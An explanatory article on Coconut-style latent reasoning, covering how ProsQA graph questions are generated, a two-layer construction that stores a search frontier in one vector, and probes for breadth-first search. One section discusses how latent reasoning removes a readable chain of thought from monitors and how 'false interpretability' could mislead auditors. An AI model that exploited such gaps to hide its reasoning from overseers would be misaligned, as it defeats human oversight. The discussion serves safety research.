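# Testing whether latent reasoning steps hold a search frontier: ProsQA and entity-distribution probes

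## Latent thoughts, graph search and the question the probes ask

Latent reasoning methods have a language model work through a problem in vectors (lists of numbers) instead of written sentences. Hao, Sukhbaatar and colleagues (2024), in *Training Large Language Models to Reason in a Continuous Latent Space*, introduced Coconut (Chain of Continuous Thought), the method that much of the later research examines. They claimed that on questions that require finding a path through a graph, the vectors let the model keep several branches open at once, as the breadth-first search algorithm does.

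Other researchers have since tested that claim, with conflicting results. Graph questions make the test possible because researchers can work out the correct search in advance. They can then compare the nodes a vector favours at a given step with the nodes a search would hold at that step. The questions usually come from ProsQA, a synthetic data set in which each question describes a directed graph of made-up concepts and asks which of two concepts a named individual belongs to.

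### From tokens to latent thoughts

A language model processes text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words. A lookup table turns each token into a vector called its embedding. The embeddings pass through a stack of layers, and each layer updates the vector at every position, partly using information from earlier positions. The vector at a position after any layer is called a hidden state. Many of these experiments use the smallest GPT-2, an old pretrained model with twelve layers and hidden states of 768 numbers.

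The output layer, at the top of the stack, is a matrix $W$ that turns the last hidden state $h_t$ into a probability for every token in the vocabulary, $\mathrm{softmax}(Wh_t)$. In ordinary generation, the model picks one token from these probabilities, looks up its embedding and uses it as the input at the next position. A forward pass is one run through the stack.

A model that writes a chain of thought produces intermediate steps before it answers. Each token it writes goes back in at the first layer, so the model gets more sequential computation than one forward pass allows. But it has to choose specific words for every step. Once a model has written that Alex is a lempus, it has committed to the lempus branch of the graph. Hao and colleagues found that models that commit to a wrong branch tend to invent edges or end at an irrelevant concept.

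Coconut leaves out the choice of words. A marker after the question opens the latent mode. The model computes the last hidden state at that marker, and this vector, unconverted, becomes the input embedding at the next position. The forward pass there yields another last hidden state, which becomes the input after that, and so on for a fixed number of rounds, until a second marker returns the model to ordinary text. With the opening marker at position $i$, the inputs up to a latent position $t$ are

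$$E_t = [e(x_1), \dots, e(x_i), h_i, h_{i+1}, \dots, h_{t-1}],$$

where $e(x)$ is the embedding of token $x$. Each $h$ that re-enters is a latent thought (Hao and colleagues say "continuous thought"), and the feeding of one thought into the computation of the next is the recurrence. Two details of this set-up matter later. The question stays in view throughout, both for the latent thoughts and for the answer. And although the model never applies $W$ to a latent thought in normal use, nothing stops a researcher from doing so, which is how most of the probes work.

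### The staged curriculum

Nobody can write down what a latent thought should contain, so Coconut starts from written solutions and removes them piece by piece. *The Illusion of Superposition?* (Rizvi-Martel, Rabusseau and Mosbach, 2026) gives an example in which Rex is a dax, every dax is both a wug and a zug, and every wug is a blicket. The question is whether Rex is a blicket or a gorple. The solution has three steps: Rex is a dax; every dax is a wug; every wug is a blicket. With one latent thought per step, the setting used for ProsQA, training goes as follows.

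| Stage | Sequence | Text that counts toward the loss |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | question, step 1, step 2, step 3, answer | steps 1 to 3 and the answer |
| 1 | question, thought 1, step 2, step 3, answer | steps 2 and 3 and the answer |
| 2 | question, thoughts 1 and 2, step 3, answer | step 3 and the answer |
| 3 | question, thoughts 1 to 3, answer | the answer |

Training reduces the loss, a penalty for giving the correct text too little probability. The loss covers only the text that remains after the thoughts, but because the whole chain of vectors is differentiable, training can use errors in that text to correct every thought before it. Hao and colleagues stress that this objective trains each thought to help with what comes next, not to compress the step it replaced.

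After one thought, the model has to write "every dax is a wug", which starts with dax, one hop (one move along an edge) from Rex. After two thoughts, it has to write "every wug is a blicket", which starts with wug, two hops from Rex. So the curriculum alone encourages the model to have the $k$-th node of the gold path (the solution chain that the data set supplies) available after $k$ thoughts. A claim of breadth-first search also requires zug to be available after two thoughts, because zug is two hops from Rex too, even though the written solution never mentions it.

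The longest ProsQA solutions have six steps, so Hao and colleagues run six training stages after the initial one. A three-step solution has no written steps left to remove after stage 3. But at test time every question gets the six thoughts of the final stage, so if each thought made one hop, a three-step question would need only the first three.

Some later experiments use a different curriculum under the same name. In *Reasoning by Superposition*, Zhu, Hao and colleagues (2025) train small models from random weights, and at stage $i$ they train the model to output only the $i$-th node of the gold path after $i$ thoughts. As Rizvi-Martel and colleagues point out, a model trained this way never sees the whole written solution.

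### Breadth-first search on five nodes

A graph has nodes A to E and the arrows A→B, A→C, B→C, B→D and C→E. The task is to get from A to E.

Depth-first search follows one branch as far as it goes. It might move from A to B to D, find no way out of D, back up to B, try C and arrive at E. The path it finds, A→B→C→E, has three edges, although A→C→E has only two. Breadth-first search expands every node at one distance before it goes further. Starting from A, it reaches B and C in the first round and D and E in the second. It never has to back up, but it has to keep several nodes in memory at a time.

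The frontier is the set of nodes whose shortest distance from the start is exactly the current number of hops. The reachable set holds all nodes within that number of hops, so the frontier is its newest layer. *Not All Thinking is Created Equal* (Cheng and Zhang, 2026), a study of small models on an extended ProsQA, defines the frontier differently. It builds each frontier from all successors of the previous one, including nodes already reached, so a node is in the frontier at depth $d$ if any path of exactly $d$ edges leads to it from the start.

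| Hops | Frontier | Reachable set | Ends of paths with exactly that many edges |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | A | A | A |
| 1 | B, C | A, B, C | B, C |
| 2 | D, E | A, B, C, D, E | C, D, E |
| 3 | none | A, B, C, D, E | E |

If a probe finds C in the second latent thought, C is left over from the previous round under the shortest-distance definition but belongs to the frontier under Cheng and Zhang's. The same measurement can therefore count for or against a search, depending on which definition the researcher uses.

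Language models can also search with the help of an external program. In Tree of Thoughts, as described in the survey *When LLM Meets Tree Search* (2026), the program keeps a fixed number of the best partial solutions at each step and prompts the model to extend them. Coconut has no such program, so any search must take place in the vectors.

### The search hypothesis and its main rival

The simplest form of the hypothesis is that after $k$ latent thoughts, the vector represents the nodes $k$ hops from the start. Proponents of the hypothesis hold two versions of it.

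Hao and colleagues interpret a latent thought as carrying several possible next steps, with unequal weights that act as estimates of how promising each step is. They contrast this with greedy search. In the example they print, the highest-weighted concept after two thoughts is not a child of the highest-weighted concept after one, so the model cannot have discarded the other branches at the first step.

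Zhu and colleagues prove that a two-layer transformer (the standard language-model architecture) can have weights that make its $c$-th thought an equal-weight sum of the embeddings of all nodes reachable within $c$ steps. These nodes are the reachable set, which on the toy graph would still contain A after two hops. In the models they train, however, the frontier nodes stand out from the rest. The proof shows that this kind of search is possible, but only experiments can show whether a given model has learned it. *When LLM Meets Tree Search* overlooks this distinction when it repeats Coconut's claim of breadth-first search as an established result.

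Rizvi-Martel and colleagues offer the main rival account, in which a fine-tuned Coconut model (one that starts from a pretrained language model) obtains the answer in a single forward pass as it processes the question, then copies that answer through the latent thoughts.

Several features of the set-up make this plausible. The question contains all the edges and both candidate answers, and the model can look back at them when it answers. The loss rewards correct text however the model arrives at it. The strongest theoretical argument for needing the recurrence is that a transformer with a fixed number of layers cannot decide reachability on graphs of every size. But Zhu and colleagues, who cite that result, also cite a proof that it is enough for the number of layers to grow with the logarithm of the input size. ProsQA solutions take at most six steps, and a pretrained GPT-2 has twelve layers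 to work through them before the first latent thought is fed back in.

The rival account also does not specify how the model gets the answer so early. The model could trace the path within the layers of one forward pass, which would be a kind of search, though not one spread over latent thoughts. Or it could pick up a statistical regularity that identifies the right candidate. Zhang, Tang and colleagues (2025) lean toward the second possibility in *Do Latent Tokens Think?*, where they describe Coconut's latent thoughts as placeholders that conceal a dependence on shortcuts.

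The two hypotheses make different predictions about the intermediate thoughts. If Coconut searches, the nodes it favours should move outward through the graph with each thought, and it should favour the target (the correct answer node) most only when the search reaches it. If the model has the answer from the start, it should favour the target most from the first thought on. Both hypotheses predict that the final thought favours the target, so that result can't distinguish between them.

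### Decodable, used, computed by search

Much of the disagreement comes from treating claims of different strength as if they were the same. Aswal, Ferraz and colleagues (2026), in *Observable Patterns Are Not Explanations*, distinguish information that an observer can find in a model's vectors from information that the model's behaviour depends on. Showing that the model searches requires a further step beyond showing this dependence.

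Nodes are **decodable** from a vector if an observer can recover them from it. Suppose that on the toy graph a probe of the first latent thought returns B and C. This shows that the vector carries information about those nodes, but it is weak evidence of search. The model computed the vector from a question that names every node, and the curriculum trains it to name a node one hop out at this point. A model that cannot tell which child of A is correct will also spread its probability over the children, whether or not it is searching. Testing for search therefore requires control models, such as one that goes through the same curriculum with learned filler tokens in place of latent thoughts and so has no recurrence.

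A latent thought is **used** if the answer depends on what its vector contains. To show this, a researcher has to delete the latent thoughts, or swap in a thought from a different question, and see whether the answer changes. The two interventions can give different results. Aswal and colleagues note that a model may answer correctly without its thoughts because another part of the network takes over, yet still respond when those thoughts are altered. They therefore treat use as a matter of degree.

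The nodes in a thought are **computed by search** if the model finds them by following the graph's edges from the nodes in the previous thought. If replacing a thought changes the answer, the model uses that thought, but it may not have searched. The answer would also change if the thought only carried a finished answer to the place where the model writes it down.

On the toy graph, stronger evidence would come from erasing only C from the first latent thought. If the model expands a frontier, E should then be missing from the second thought, because the only arrow into E comes from C. E should appear one thought late, by the detour A→B→C→E, and D should be unaffected. If the model had instead found E while reading the question, erasing C should have little effect on E. Real vectors do not separate so neatly into nodes, but Cheng and Zhang apply a related logic when they swap the destinations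 of two edges at a chosen depth and look for the latent thought at which the change begins to affect the answer.

### What oversight loses with the written steps

People who supervise language models can read a written chain of thought for signs of harmful or deceptive behaviour. The text is an imperfect guide, since models sometimes write reasons that had little to do with their answer. When a model reasons in latent thoughts instead, supervisors don't have this text to inspect.

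It is unclear how much monitoring ability is lost when reasoning is latent rather than written. In *Does Out-of-Sight Equal Out-of-Mind in CoT Monitorability?*, Ferreira, Aziz and Titov (2026) inserted hints into questions and tested whether a monitor could tell when a hint had changed a model's answer. Success depended more on the type of task and on access to the model's internals than on whether the reasoning was written or latent. The most consistent monitor was a classifier applied to the hidden states at the answer. The experiment covers one narrow behaviour in models of about a billion parameters, so it offers mild reassurance at best.

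It does suggest that oversight of latent reasoners will depend on reading vectors, which becomes a practical problem when the model doesn't use the information that can be decoded from them. Aswal and colleagues call the danger "false interpretability", where an auditor monitors structure in the latent thoughts that looks like an explanation, while a different computation produces the model's behaviour.

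## How a ProsQA question is generated

Comparing latent thoughts with a search requires many questions and the complete graph behind each one. Hao and colleagues wrote a generator that produces both. They wrote its questions in the style of an older data set, ProntoQA, but built the graphs differently because ProntoQA's puzzles needed little searching.

### ProntoQA

Saparov and He (2022), in *Language Models Are Greedy Reasoners*, introduced ProntoQA to study how language models reach their answers. They generated every question from a small fictional world written in first-order logic, so a program can turn a model's chain of thought into a formal proof and check each step. The models they tested, InstructGPT and GPT-3, were good at single deductions but did not explore the alternatives systematically when several valid deductions were available.

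Hao and colleagues use a five-hop version of ProntoQA with 9,000 training questions. In their printed example, the model must judge whether the statement "Stella is not floral" is true. The facts lead from Stella through zumpus, gorpus, rompus, yumpus and lorpus to floral, so the statement is false. Other facts branch off all along this route (Stella is also a brimpus, for instance), but each branch ends within two steps. Hao and colleagues criticize ProntoQA because its distracting branches are always small, which leaves a model with little to plan.

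Their accuracy figures fit this complaint. GPT-2 scored 98.8 percent on ProntoQA when fine-tuned to write out its steps and 93.8 percent when fine-tuned to answer directly. On ProsQA, the same two methods scored 77.5 and 76.7 percent. Random guessing gives 50 percent on either data set, so a model could score 76.7 percent by solving slightly more than half of the questions and guessing the rest.

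ProsQA (Proof with Search Question-Answering) arranges its concepts in a directed acyclic graph, rather than the tree used in ProntoQA. Several routes can lead to the same concept, but no route returns to its start. ProsQA also replaces ProntoQA's true-or-false judgement with a choice between two concepts. This makes probing easier because the answer is itself a node, so a researcher can track its probability across latent reasoning steps in the same distribution as the nodes leading to it.

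### Growing the graph

The generator starts with two nodes, numbered 0 and 1, and no edges. Node 0 will be the individual the question asks about. Node 1 is the root of a second family of nodes, which will supply the wrong answer. The generator then adds nodes one at a time until the graph reaches a target size, choosing each new node's parents from the existing nodes. Every edge therefore runs from an older node to a newer one, so the graph can't contain a cycle, and nodes 0 and 1 never have parents.

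For each new node, the generator first draws a number of parents from a Poisson distribution with a mean of 1.5. About 22 percent of draws give no parents, 33 percent give one and 44 percent give two or more. Hao and colleagues do not explain this choice. A node that draws no parents becomes a new starting point, not descended from either root. Nodes with several parents can give the graph more than one path to the answer.

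A second random number, between 0 and 1, decides which existing nodes may serve as parents:

- Up to 0.35, the generator excludes every node in node 1's family, so the new node cannot descend from node 1.
- Between 0.35 and 0.7, it excludes every node in node 0's family, so the new node cannot descend from node 0.
- From 0.7 upward, it allows any node.

Early in the process there may be fewer permitted parents than the Poisson draw asks for. The generator then lowers the number to match.

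The generator gives every node a label from 0 to 3 that records which families it belongs to. In binary, the right digit is 1 if the node belongs to node 0's family, and the left digit is 1 if it belongs to node 1's family. Each root belongs to its own family.

| Label | In binary | Family | Possible role in the question |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 00 | neither | distractor |
| 1 | 01 | node 0 only | correct answer |
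| 2 | 10 | node 1 only | wrong answer |
| 3 | 11 | both | distractor |

A new node's label is the bitwise OR of its parents' labels, so each bit is 1 if it is 1 in at least one parent's label. For example, parents with labels 1 and 2 produce a child with label 3. Any child of a node with label 3 also has label 3, so once a node belongs to both families, all its descendants do too.

The generator restricts the choice of parents to keep the two families separate. If every new node could have any parents, the families would gradually merge, and few concepts would remain that only node 1 can reach. Under the restriction, a node can receive label 3, which marks membership in both families, only in the 30 percent of cases where the generator allows any parent, so on average at most 30 percent of the new nodes belong to both.

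The equal shares of 0.35 also keep the families similar in size. Hao and colleagues wanted this balance to prevent shortcuts, presumably because a model might recognise a wrong answer from a tiny family without following any path. Even with this balance, *Are Latent Reasoning Models Easily Interpretable?* (2026) reports that Coconut can solve ProsQA without latent thoughts.

The last random choice is which of the permitted nodes become parents. The generator gives each candidate $c$ the weight

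$$w(c) = 1 + 1.5\,d(c),$$

where $d(c)$ is the candidate's depth below a root, and draws parents in proportion to these weights. A root has weight 1, and a node three edges down has weight 5.5, so the generator is five and a half times as likely to pick the deeper node. Hao and colleagues added the weighting to make solutions longer. With equal weights, more of the new nodes would attach near the roots, where a model can reach them in a hop or two.

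### From graph to question

Once the graph is complete, nodes without parents get people's names, such as Alex or Jack, and all other nodes get invented concept names, such as lorpus. An edge from a person becomes a sentence like "Tom is a terpus", and an edge from a concept becomes one like "Every terpus is a brimpus". The concept names have no fixed meaning, so lempus can be the answer to one question and a dead end in the next.

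The question asks whether node 0, the person, is one concept or another. The correct answer is a leaf (a node with no outgoing edges) with label 1, and the wrong answer is a leaf with label 2. Only the correct concept can be reached by a path from the person. Because both candidates are leaves, checking whether some sentence begins with "Every lempus" doesn't distinguish them. The generator also randomizes their order, so always picking the first gives no advantage.

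The published algorithm leaves out at least one rule, which must discard questions whose answer is too close to the person. The algorithm as published allows a leaf with label 1 to be a single hop from the person, but Rizvi-Martel and colleagues report that solutions in the data set take three to six hops.

In an appendix, Rizvi-Martel and colleagues describe the task as finding the entity that a start node reaches after a specified number of hops. This differs from ProsQA, where the question doesn't specify the number of hops and the model has to discover how far away the answer is. A question that gave a number of hops but no candidates would often have several correct answers. Rizvi-Martel and colleagues use the two-choice form in their experiments, so the slip does not affect their results.

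### The size of the data set

ProsQA has 17,886 training questions, 300 validation questions and 500 test questions. A difference of one percentage point in accuracy is five test questions or three validation questions, so small differences are limited evidence.

The average graph has 23.0 nodes and 36.0 edges. The shortest path from the person to the correct answer has 3.8 edges on average, and there are 1.6 such paths per question on average, so some questions have shortest paths other than the gold path. Hao and colleagues accept any shortest path as correct when they grade written reasoning. A probe that checks only for the gold path's nodes would count a model as wrong for favouring a node on another shortest path.

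The average number of edges is higher than the algorithm seems to allow. A graph of 23 nodes has 21 besides the roots, and at 1.5 parents each, these give at most 31.5 edges on average. One possible explanation is that the count of 23 leaves out isolated nodes, which have no parents or children and so appear in no sentence. The algorithm should produce some of these, because it often draws zero parents and rarely picks a shallow node as a parent. The step that discards questions with nearby answers may also favour graphs with more edges.

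### "Is Tom a lempus or scrompus?"

Hao and colleagues print one ProsQA question in full. It has 18 nodes and 23 edges, so it is smaller than average. Three of the nodes are people (Tom, Alex and Davis), and the question is whether Tom is a lempus or a scrompus. Ten of the edges are within Tom's reach:

| From | To |
|---|---|
| Tom | terpus, dumpus |
| terpus | fompus, gerpus, brimpus, lorpus |
| fompus | yerpus |
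| gerpus | brimpus, lorpus |
| brimpus | lempus |

The other thirteen are not:

| From | To |
|---|---|
| Alex | rempus |
| Davis | shumpus, fompus |
| shumpus | rempus, yimpus, timpus, boompus, rorpus |
| rempus | rorpus |
| rorpus | scrompus, yimpus |
| yimpus | boompus |
| boompus | timpus |

The question lists these facts in mixed order. The gold path is Tom→terpus→brimpus→lempus, but its first step, that Tom is a terpus, appears in the eleventh sentence, after the other two steps.

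Lempus is three hops from Tom, and scrompus is three hops from both Alex and Davis, so the wrong answer is at the end of a chain as long as the correct one. Either Alex or Davis could be node 1. If node 1 is Davis, fompus has one parent from each family (terpus and Davis) and gets label 3, which passes on to yerpus. If node 1 is Alex, Davis is an unrelated starting point with label 0, and fompus and yerpus have label 1. In both cases, lempus has label 1 and scrompus has label 2.

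A breadth-first search from Tom goes as follows. The last column also counts nodes that the search has already reached.

| Hops | Frontier | Gold path | Ends of paths with exactly that many edges |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | Tom | Tom | Tom |
| 1 | terpus, dumpus | terpus | terpus, dumpus |
| 2 | fompus, gerpus, brimpus, lorpus | brimpus | fompus, gerpus, brimpus, lorpus |
| 3 | lempus, yerpus | lempus | brimpus, lorpus, lempus, yerpus |
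| 4 | none | none | lempus |

Dumpus is a dead end, so terpus is the only useful choice at the first hop. The second hop has four candidates. Lorpus is another dead end, fompus leads only to yerpus, and brimpus leads to the answer. Gerpus also leads to the answer, but by the detour Tom→terpus→gerpus→brimpus→lempus, which is one edge longer than the gold path. Because of this detour, brimpus and lempus appear a second time in the last column.

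After three hops, the search has reached nine nodes, including Tom, and cannot reach the other nine. Coconut uses six latent thoughts, so from the fourth thought on there is no frontier to compare with, and a researcher can only check whether the model retains the answer.

Tom's question is an easy test of planning. Its wrong branches are no longer than those in Stella's ProntoQA question, and a model that moved between nodes at random would have a fair chance of reaching lempus. The larger question about Alex, which Hao and colleagues use to illustrate search, has four concepts to choose from at the first hop alone, only one of them a leaf.

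### The symbolic version

Zhu and colleagues rewrite ProsQA without English for the small models they train from random weights. Each node has its own token in the vocabulary. Each edge is three tokens: the node it leaves, the node it enters and a marker that ends the edge. A question consists of an opening marker, the edges, a question marker, the two candidates, a reasoning marker and the start node, in that order. A graph with $m$ edges therefore takes $3m + 6$ tokens, so Tom's question would take 75. The latent thoughts immediately follow the start node, whose embedding they treat as thought zero.

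The symbolic version gives each node its own token, which avoids multi-token names. GPT-2 splits an invented word such as "scrompus" into several tokens. Hao and colleagues therefore find a concept's probability by switching the model back to text after some number of thoughts and multiplying the probabilities of all the tokens in the name. Reading the output layer once at a latent thought would give the probability of only the first token of each name, and two names may begin with the same token. Each symbolic node has exactly one entry in the output layer and one embedding, and Zhu and colleagues can use the embeddings to measure how similar a latent thought is to every node in the graph.

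The symbolic version also removes English syntax, so a model that reads triplets handles only nodes and a few markers. It doesn't have to learn that "Tom is a terpus" and "Every terpus is a brimpus" both describe edges, or allow for words like "every" and "is" in its output. Rizvi-Martel and colleagues use a symbolic vocabulary of 40 tokens for the models they train from scratch.

Zhu and colleagues keep only questions with solutions of three or four hops, which leaves 14,785 for training, 257 for validation and 419 for testing. The training graphs are about as large as before, averaging 22.8 nodes and 36.5 edges, but the average solution is shorter, at 3.5 hops. That average implies about as many three-hop solutions as four-hop ones. The counts also imply that at least 83 percent of the original training questions have three or four hops. Rizvi-Martel and colleagues describe ProsQA solutions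 as concentrated at four and five hops, which is hard to reconcile with these numbers.

Rizvi-Martel and colleagues gave their fine-tuned models questions in English and their models trained from scratch questions in symbols. This difference complicates one of the main comparisons in this research, the one between the two kinds of model. If a probe finds a frontier only in models trained from scratch, possible causes include the lack of pretraining and the simpler input.

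### What a known graph lets researchers check

A ProsQA graph determines which nodes to expect at each hop. There is no equivalent list of the intermediate results a model should have at each point in a mathematical word problem, because the calculations may have many valid orders.

In Tom's question, the second latent thought should favour fompus, gerpus, brimpus and lorpus if the model is searching, or lempus if it has already worked out the answer. The graph has 18 nodes, so a vector that favoured no node over any other would still give the four frontier nodes a baseline of 22 percent of the probability. The frontier at the third hop has only two nodes, so its baseline is 11 percent. Comparisons of the frontier's share across thoughts have to allow for this change in size.

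Rizvi-Martel and colleagues sort nodes at each step into the correct next node, wrong neighbours, the target and all others. They define wrong neighbours as adjacent nodes that do not lead to the correct path. For Tom's second hop, brimpus is the correct next node, and fompus and lorpus are wrong neighbours. Gerpus is harder to classify because it is not on the gold path but has an edge to brimpus, so a model that favours gerpus can still reach the answer.

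*Rethinking Fixed-Horizon Latent Reasoning* (2026) uses the known depths to summarise the whole data set in one number, a rank correlation of 0.833 between a node's depth and the latent step at which it gains support. A value of 1 would mean perfect agreement, so deeper nodes tend to gain support later. But the staged curriculum already encourages this order along the gold path, so a high correlation is weak evidence that the model also follows the other branches.

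Because a program can solve any ProsQA graph, researchers can also change a question and know the new answer. *Final Checkpoints Are Not Enough* (2026) describes single-sentence edits that make the wrong candidate the correct one, each confirmed by a breadth-first search. This produced 405 usable edits from the 500 test questions. In Tom's question, changing "Every brimpus is a lempus" to "Every brimpus is a scrompus" would be enough, because lempus has no other incoming edge. Changing "Every terpus is a brimpus" to "Every terpus is a scrompus" would not work, because Tom could still reach lempus through gerpus and both answers would be correct.

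## How one vector could hold a whole search frontier

To carry out a breadth-first search with latent thoughts, a model has to represent many nodes in one vector and expand all of them in one forward pass. Zhu and colleagues prove that a two-layer transformer can do both. They set the weights by hand, so the proof doesn't depend on training, and their construction predicts exact numbers that researchers could check with a probe.

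### Storing a set as a sum

The inner product of two vectors is the sum of the products of their matching entries. Zhu and colleagues assume that the token embeddings are orthonormal, meaning each has an inner product of 1 with itself and 0 with every other embedding. For instance, three tokens could have the embeddings (1, 0, 0), (0, 1, 0) and (0, 0, 1).

A sum of such embeddings records which tokens are in a set. Adding the first two gives (1, 1, 0), which has an inner product of 1 with each of the first two embeddings and 0 with the third. A sum of $K$ embeddings has length $\sqrt{K}$, so dividing it by $\sqrt{K}$ gives a vector of length 1. This vector has an inner product of $1/\sqrt{K}$ with the embedding of each token in the set and 0 with every other embedding.

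### The two layers

The construction takes questions in the symbolic format, which represents each edge as a source node, a destination node and an edge marker. It divides every hidden state into four blocks of coordinates. The content block holds the token or latent thought at that position, two buffer blocks hold information copied from other positions, and the fourth encodes the position itself.

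Attention copies information between positions. An attention head computes a query at the current position and a key at every position up to that point, then takes the inner product of the query with each key. A softmax turns these inner products into weights that sum to one. The head then takes the weighted sum of a third set of vectors, the values, and writes the result at the current position.

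**Layer 1** collects the two ends of each edge. At each edge marker, one head copies the source from two positions back into the first buffer, and another copies the destination from one position back into the second. For example, the marker after "terpus brimpus" then holds "terpus" in the first buffer and "brimpus" in the second. Two more heads copy the candidate answers to the reasoning marker, and a fifth copies the last latent thought to the answer marker. Everywhere else, the heads attend to the opening marker, which contributes nothing. The same weights work wherever an edge appears in the question, because in the usual sinusoidal position codes, a shift by a fixed number of positions is always the same rotation. Zhu and colleagues also give a version for rotary position codes, another common type.

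**Layer 2** expands the search. The query is the content of the current latent thought, and the key at each edge marker is the edge's source. Their inner product is positive if the thought contains the source and zero if it doesn't. A large scaling factor, $\tau$, makes the softmax divide almost all the attention equally among the edges that leave nodes in the thought. The value at each marker is the edge's destination, so the head adds the destinations of all those edges to the thought at once.

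The resulting vector gives older nodes larger weights than new ones. It also contains traces of unrelated tokens, because a softmax never gives any position a weight of exactly zero. The feed-forward step, a small network that processes each position separately, corrects both problems. It sets the vector's weight on each token to 1 if that weight is at least $1/(4n)$ and to 0 otherwise, where $n$ is the number of nodes. Normalization then rescales the vector to length 1.

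### Lemma 2 and Theorem 1

Let $V_c$ be the reachable set after $c$ hops, and let $u_v$ be the embedding of node $v$. Lemma 2 gives the $c$-th latent thought as

$$t_c = \frac{1}{\sqrt{|V_c|}} \sum_{v \in V_c} u_v,$$

the sum of the embeddings of all nodes reachable within $c$ hops, divided by the square root of their number.

The proof is by induction. Thought zero is the embedding of the start node, the only node reachable in zero hops, so the formula holds for thought zero. Suppose it holds for thought $c$. Layer 2 keeps the nodes already in the thought and adds every node one edge further on, which gives exactly the nodes reachable within $c + 1$ hops. The feed-forward step and normalization give these nodes equal weights, so the formula also holds for thought $c + 1$.

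By Theorem 1, the same two-layer model picks the reachable candidate whenever the number of thoughts exceeds the graph's diameter, which is the most hops needed to get from any node to another it can reach. At the answer marker, the model adds the last thought and the two candidates. The reachable candidate appears in both the thought and the candidate pair, so it gets a weight of 2 before normalization, while no other token gets more than 1.

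One set of weights solves every graph up to a chosen number of nodes, provided the whole sequence stays below a chosen length and exactly one candidate is reachable. The theorem requires more thoughts than the graph's diameter, which can be more than a question needs. In Tom's graph the diameter is five, the distance from Alex to timpus, so the theorem requires six thoughts. Tom's answer is only three hops away, and three thoughts are enough to find it.

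Assuming orthonormal embeddings is more restrictive, because it requires at least one dimension per token in the vocabulary. The construction also needs room for the two buffers, so its width is about three times the vocabulary size, plus the position codes. A symbolic vocabulary of 40 tokens, like the one Rizvi-Martel and colleagues use, would take 120 dimensions and fit easily into a hidden state of 768. GPT-2's vocabulary of about 50,000 tokens would take about 150,000 dimensions. Zhu and colleagues point out that the blocks could share a smaller space if their vectors were nearly orthogonal, but their proof covers only the exact case. The proof also uses a feed-forward step with an abrupt threshold, whereas GPT-2 uses a smooth function.

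A rough calculation suggests that nearly orthogonal embeddings could work for graphs as small as ProsQA's. If embeddings pointed in random directions in 768 dimensions, the inner product of any two would typically be about 0.04, positive or negative. A node outside the set would then score about 0.04 by chance, whatever the size of the set. A member of a nine-node set would score about 0.33, so it would still stand out.

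### Tom's question in numbers

For the question of whether Tom is a lempus or a scrompus, the reachable sets after one, two and three hops have 3, 7 and 9 nodes. The table shows the construction at each thought. "Edges followed" counts the edges leaving nodes in the previous thought, and the next column gives the weight of the newly reached nodes before the feed-forward step equalizes them.

| Thought | Edges followed | New nodes | Weight before equalizing | Nodes in the set | Inner product of each member |
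|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2 | terpus, dumpus | 0.29 | 3 | 0.58 |
| 2 | 6 | fompus, gerpus, brimpus, lorpus | 0.10 | 7 | 0.38 |
| 3 | 10 | lempus, yerpus | 0.06 | 9 | 0.33 |

The third thought has an inner product of 0.33 with lempus and 0 with scrompus, so it separates the two candidates. Earlier thoughts have an inner product of 0 with both. In the final output, lempus has a weight of 0.53, while scrompus, the answer marker and the other eight reached nodes have 0.27 each.

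The feed-forward step is essential here because layer 2 leaves the nodes with unequal weights. Just after layer 2 adds lempus to the third thought, lempus has a weight of only 0.06. Brimpus has 0.49, because it was already in the thought and two of the followed edges lead to it. Both weights are above the threshold, which is 0.014 for an 18-node graph, so the feed-forward step makes them equal.

Each member's inner product with the thought halves whenever the set becomes four times as large, falling to 0.1 in a set of 100 nodes. This also makes it harder for layer 2 to pick out the right edges, since it compares the thought with their source nodes. With $\tau$ set to 20, an edge that leaves a node in the thought gets about 100,000 times as much attention as an unrelated position when the thought holds one node, 47 times as much when it holds nine, and 3 times as much when it holds a hundred.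 The proof chooses $\tau$ large enough for the biggest graph allowed, but a trained model might not have such large weights.

### What a probe should find

Because the construction stores the reachable set, Tom himself stays in every thought, with the same weight as the newest nodes. A model could instead keep only the frontier and drop nodes once it had expanded them. With equal weights and length 1, the two kinds of thought would give a probe these inner products:

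| Nodes | Thought 2, reachable set | Thought 2, frontier only | Thought 3, reachable set | Thought 3, frontier only |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tom, terpus, dumpus | 0.38 | 0 | 0.33 | 0 |
| fompus, gerpus, brimpus, lorpus | 0.38 | 0.50 | 0.33 | 0 |
| lempus, yerpus | 0 | 0 | 0.33 | 0.71 |
| the nine nodes Tom cannot reach | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

Terpus should remain in the second thought if the vector holds the reachable set, but not if it holds only the frontier. By the fourth thought, there are no new nodes to add, so a reachable set would stay the same from the third thought through the sixth. A frontier would be empty by then, and a model that stored only the frontier would need another way to preserve the answer. The two-layer models that Zhu and colleagues train fall between these accounts, because they keep older nodes but favour the frontier.

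A probe that measures only the frontier's share of the stored weight could misjudge a model that follows the construction perfectly. In a correct search of Tom's question, the frontier makes up two of the three stored nodes after one thought, four of seven after two, and two of nine after three, so its share falls from 67 to 57 to 22 percent.

Converting the inner products into probabilities makes the pattern harder to see. The construction uses the node embeddings as its output layer, so at the third thought the softmax receives scores of 0.33 for reached nodes and 0 for the rest. Lempus and yerpus together would get 13 percent of the probability, compared with 11 percent if all 18 nodes in the graph scored equally. The construction still answers correctly because it only has to rank one candidate highest. A trained model can have a longer vector or a larger output matrix, which would make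 the pattern much easier to see.

### Latent steps and written steps

Zhu and colleagues use the construction to argue that latent thoughts search more efficiently than written ones. Their model needs roughly $D$ steps, where $D$ is the graph's diameter. For written reasoning in a transformer with a fixed number of layers, the best result they cite is a 2023 proof by Merrill and Sabharwal, in which the number of steps grows in proportion to $n^2$, written $O(n^2)$. For Tom's graph, $D$ is 5 and $n^2$ is 324, though the 324 leaves out a constant factor.

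A model could write Tom's gold path in three steps if it could already identify the correct branches. Otherwise, it may need extra steps to back out of wrong ones. A latent thought that holds every option can postpone the choice until the candidates determine which branch is correct.

The $n^2$ figure is an upper bound, however. That many written steps are enough, but fewer might be too, so the comparison does not establish a strict separation. Proving one would require a lower bound showing that no model of this kind can solve the problem with about $D$ written steps. Zhu and colleagues acknowledge this uncertainty and leave the lower bound to future work.

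The true gap may be smaller than the one between $D$ and $n^2$. A written breadth-first search could list each node as it reached it, which would take nine entries for Tom and at most $n$ for any graph. This informal count isn't a proof, because the model would also have to find the correct next entry every time with a fixed number of layers, but it suggests that the best known method may use more steps than necessary.

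### Why training on one path might produce several nodes

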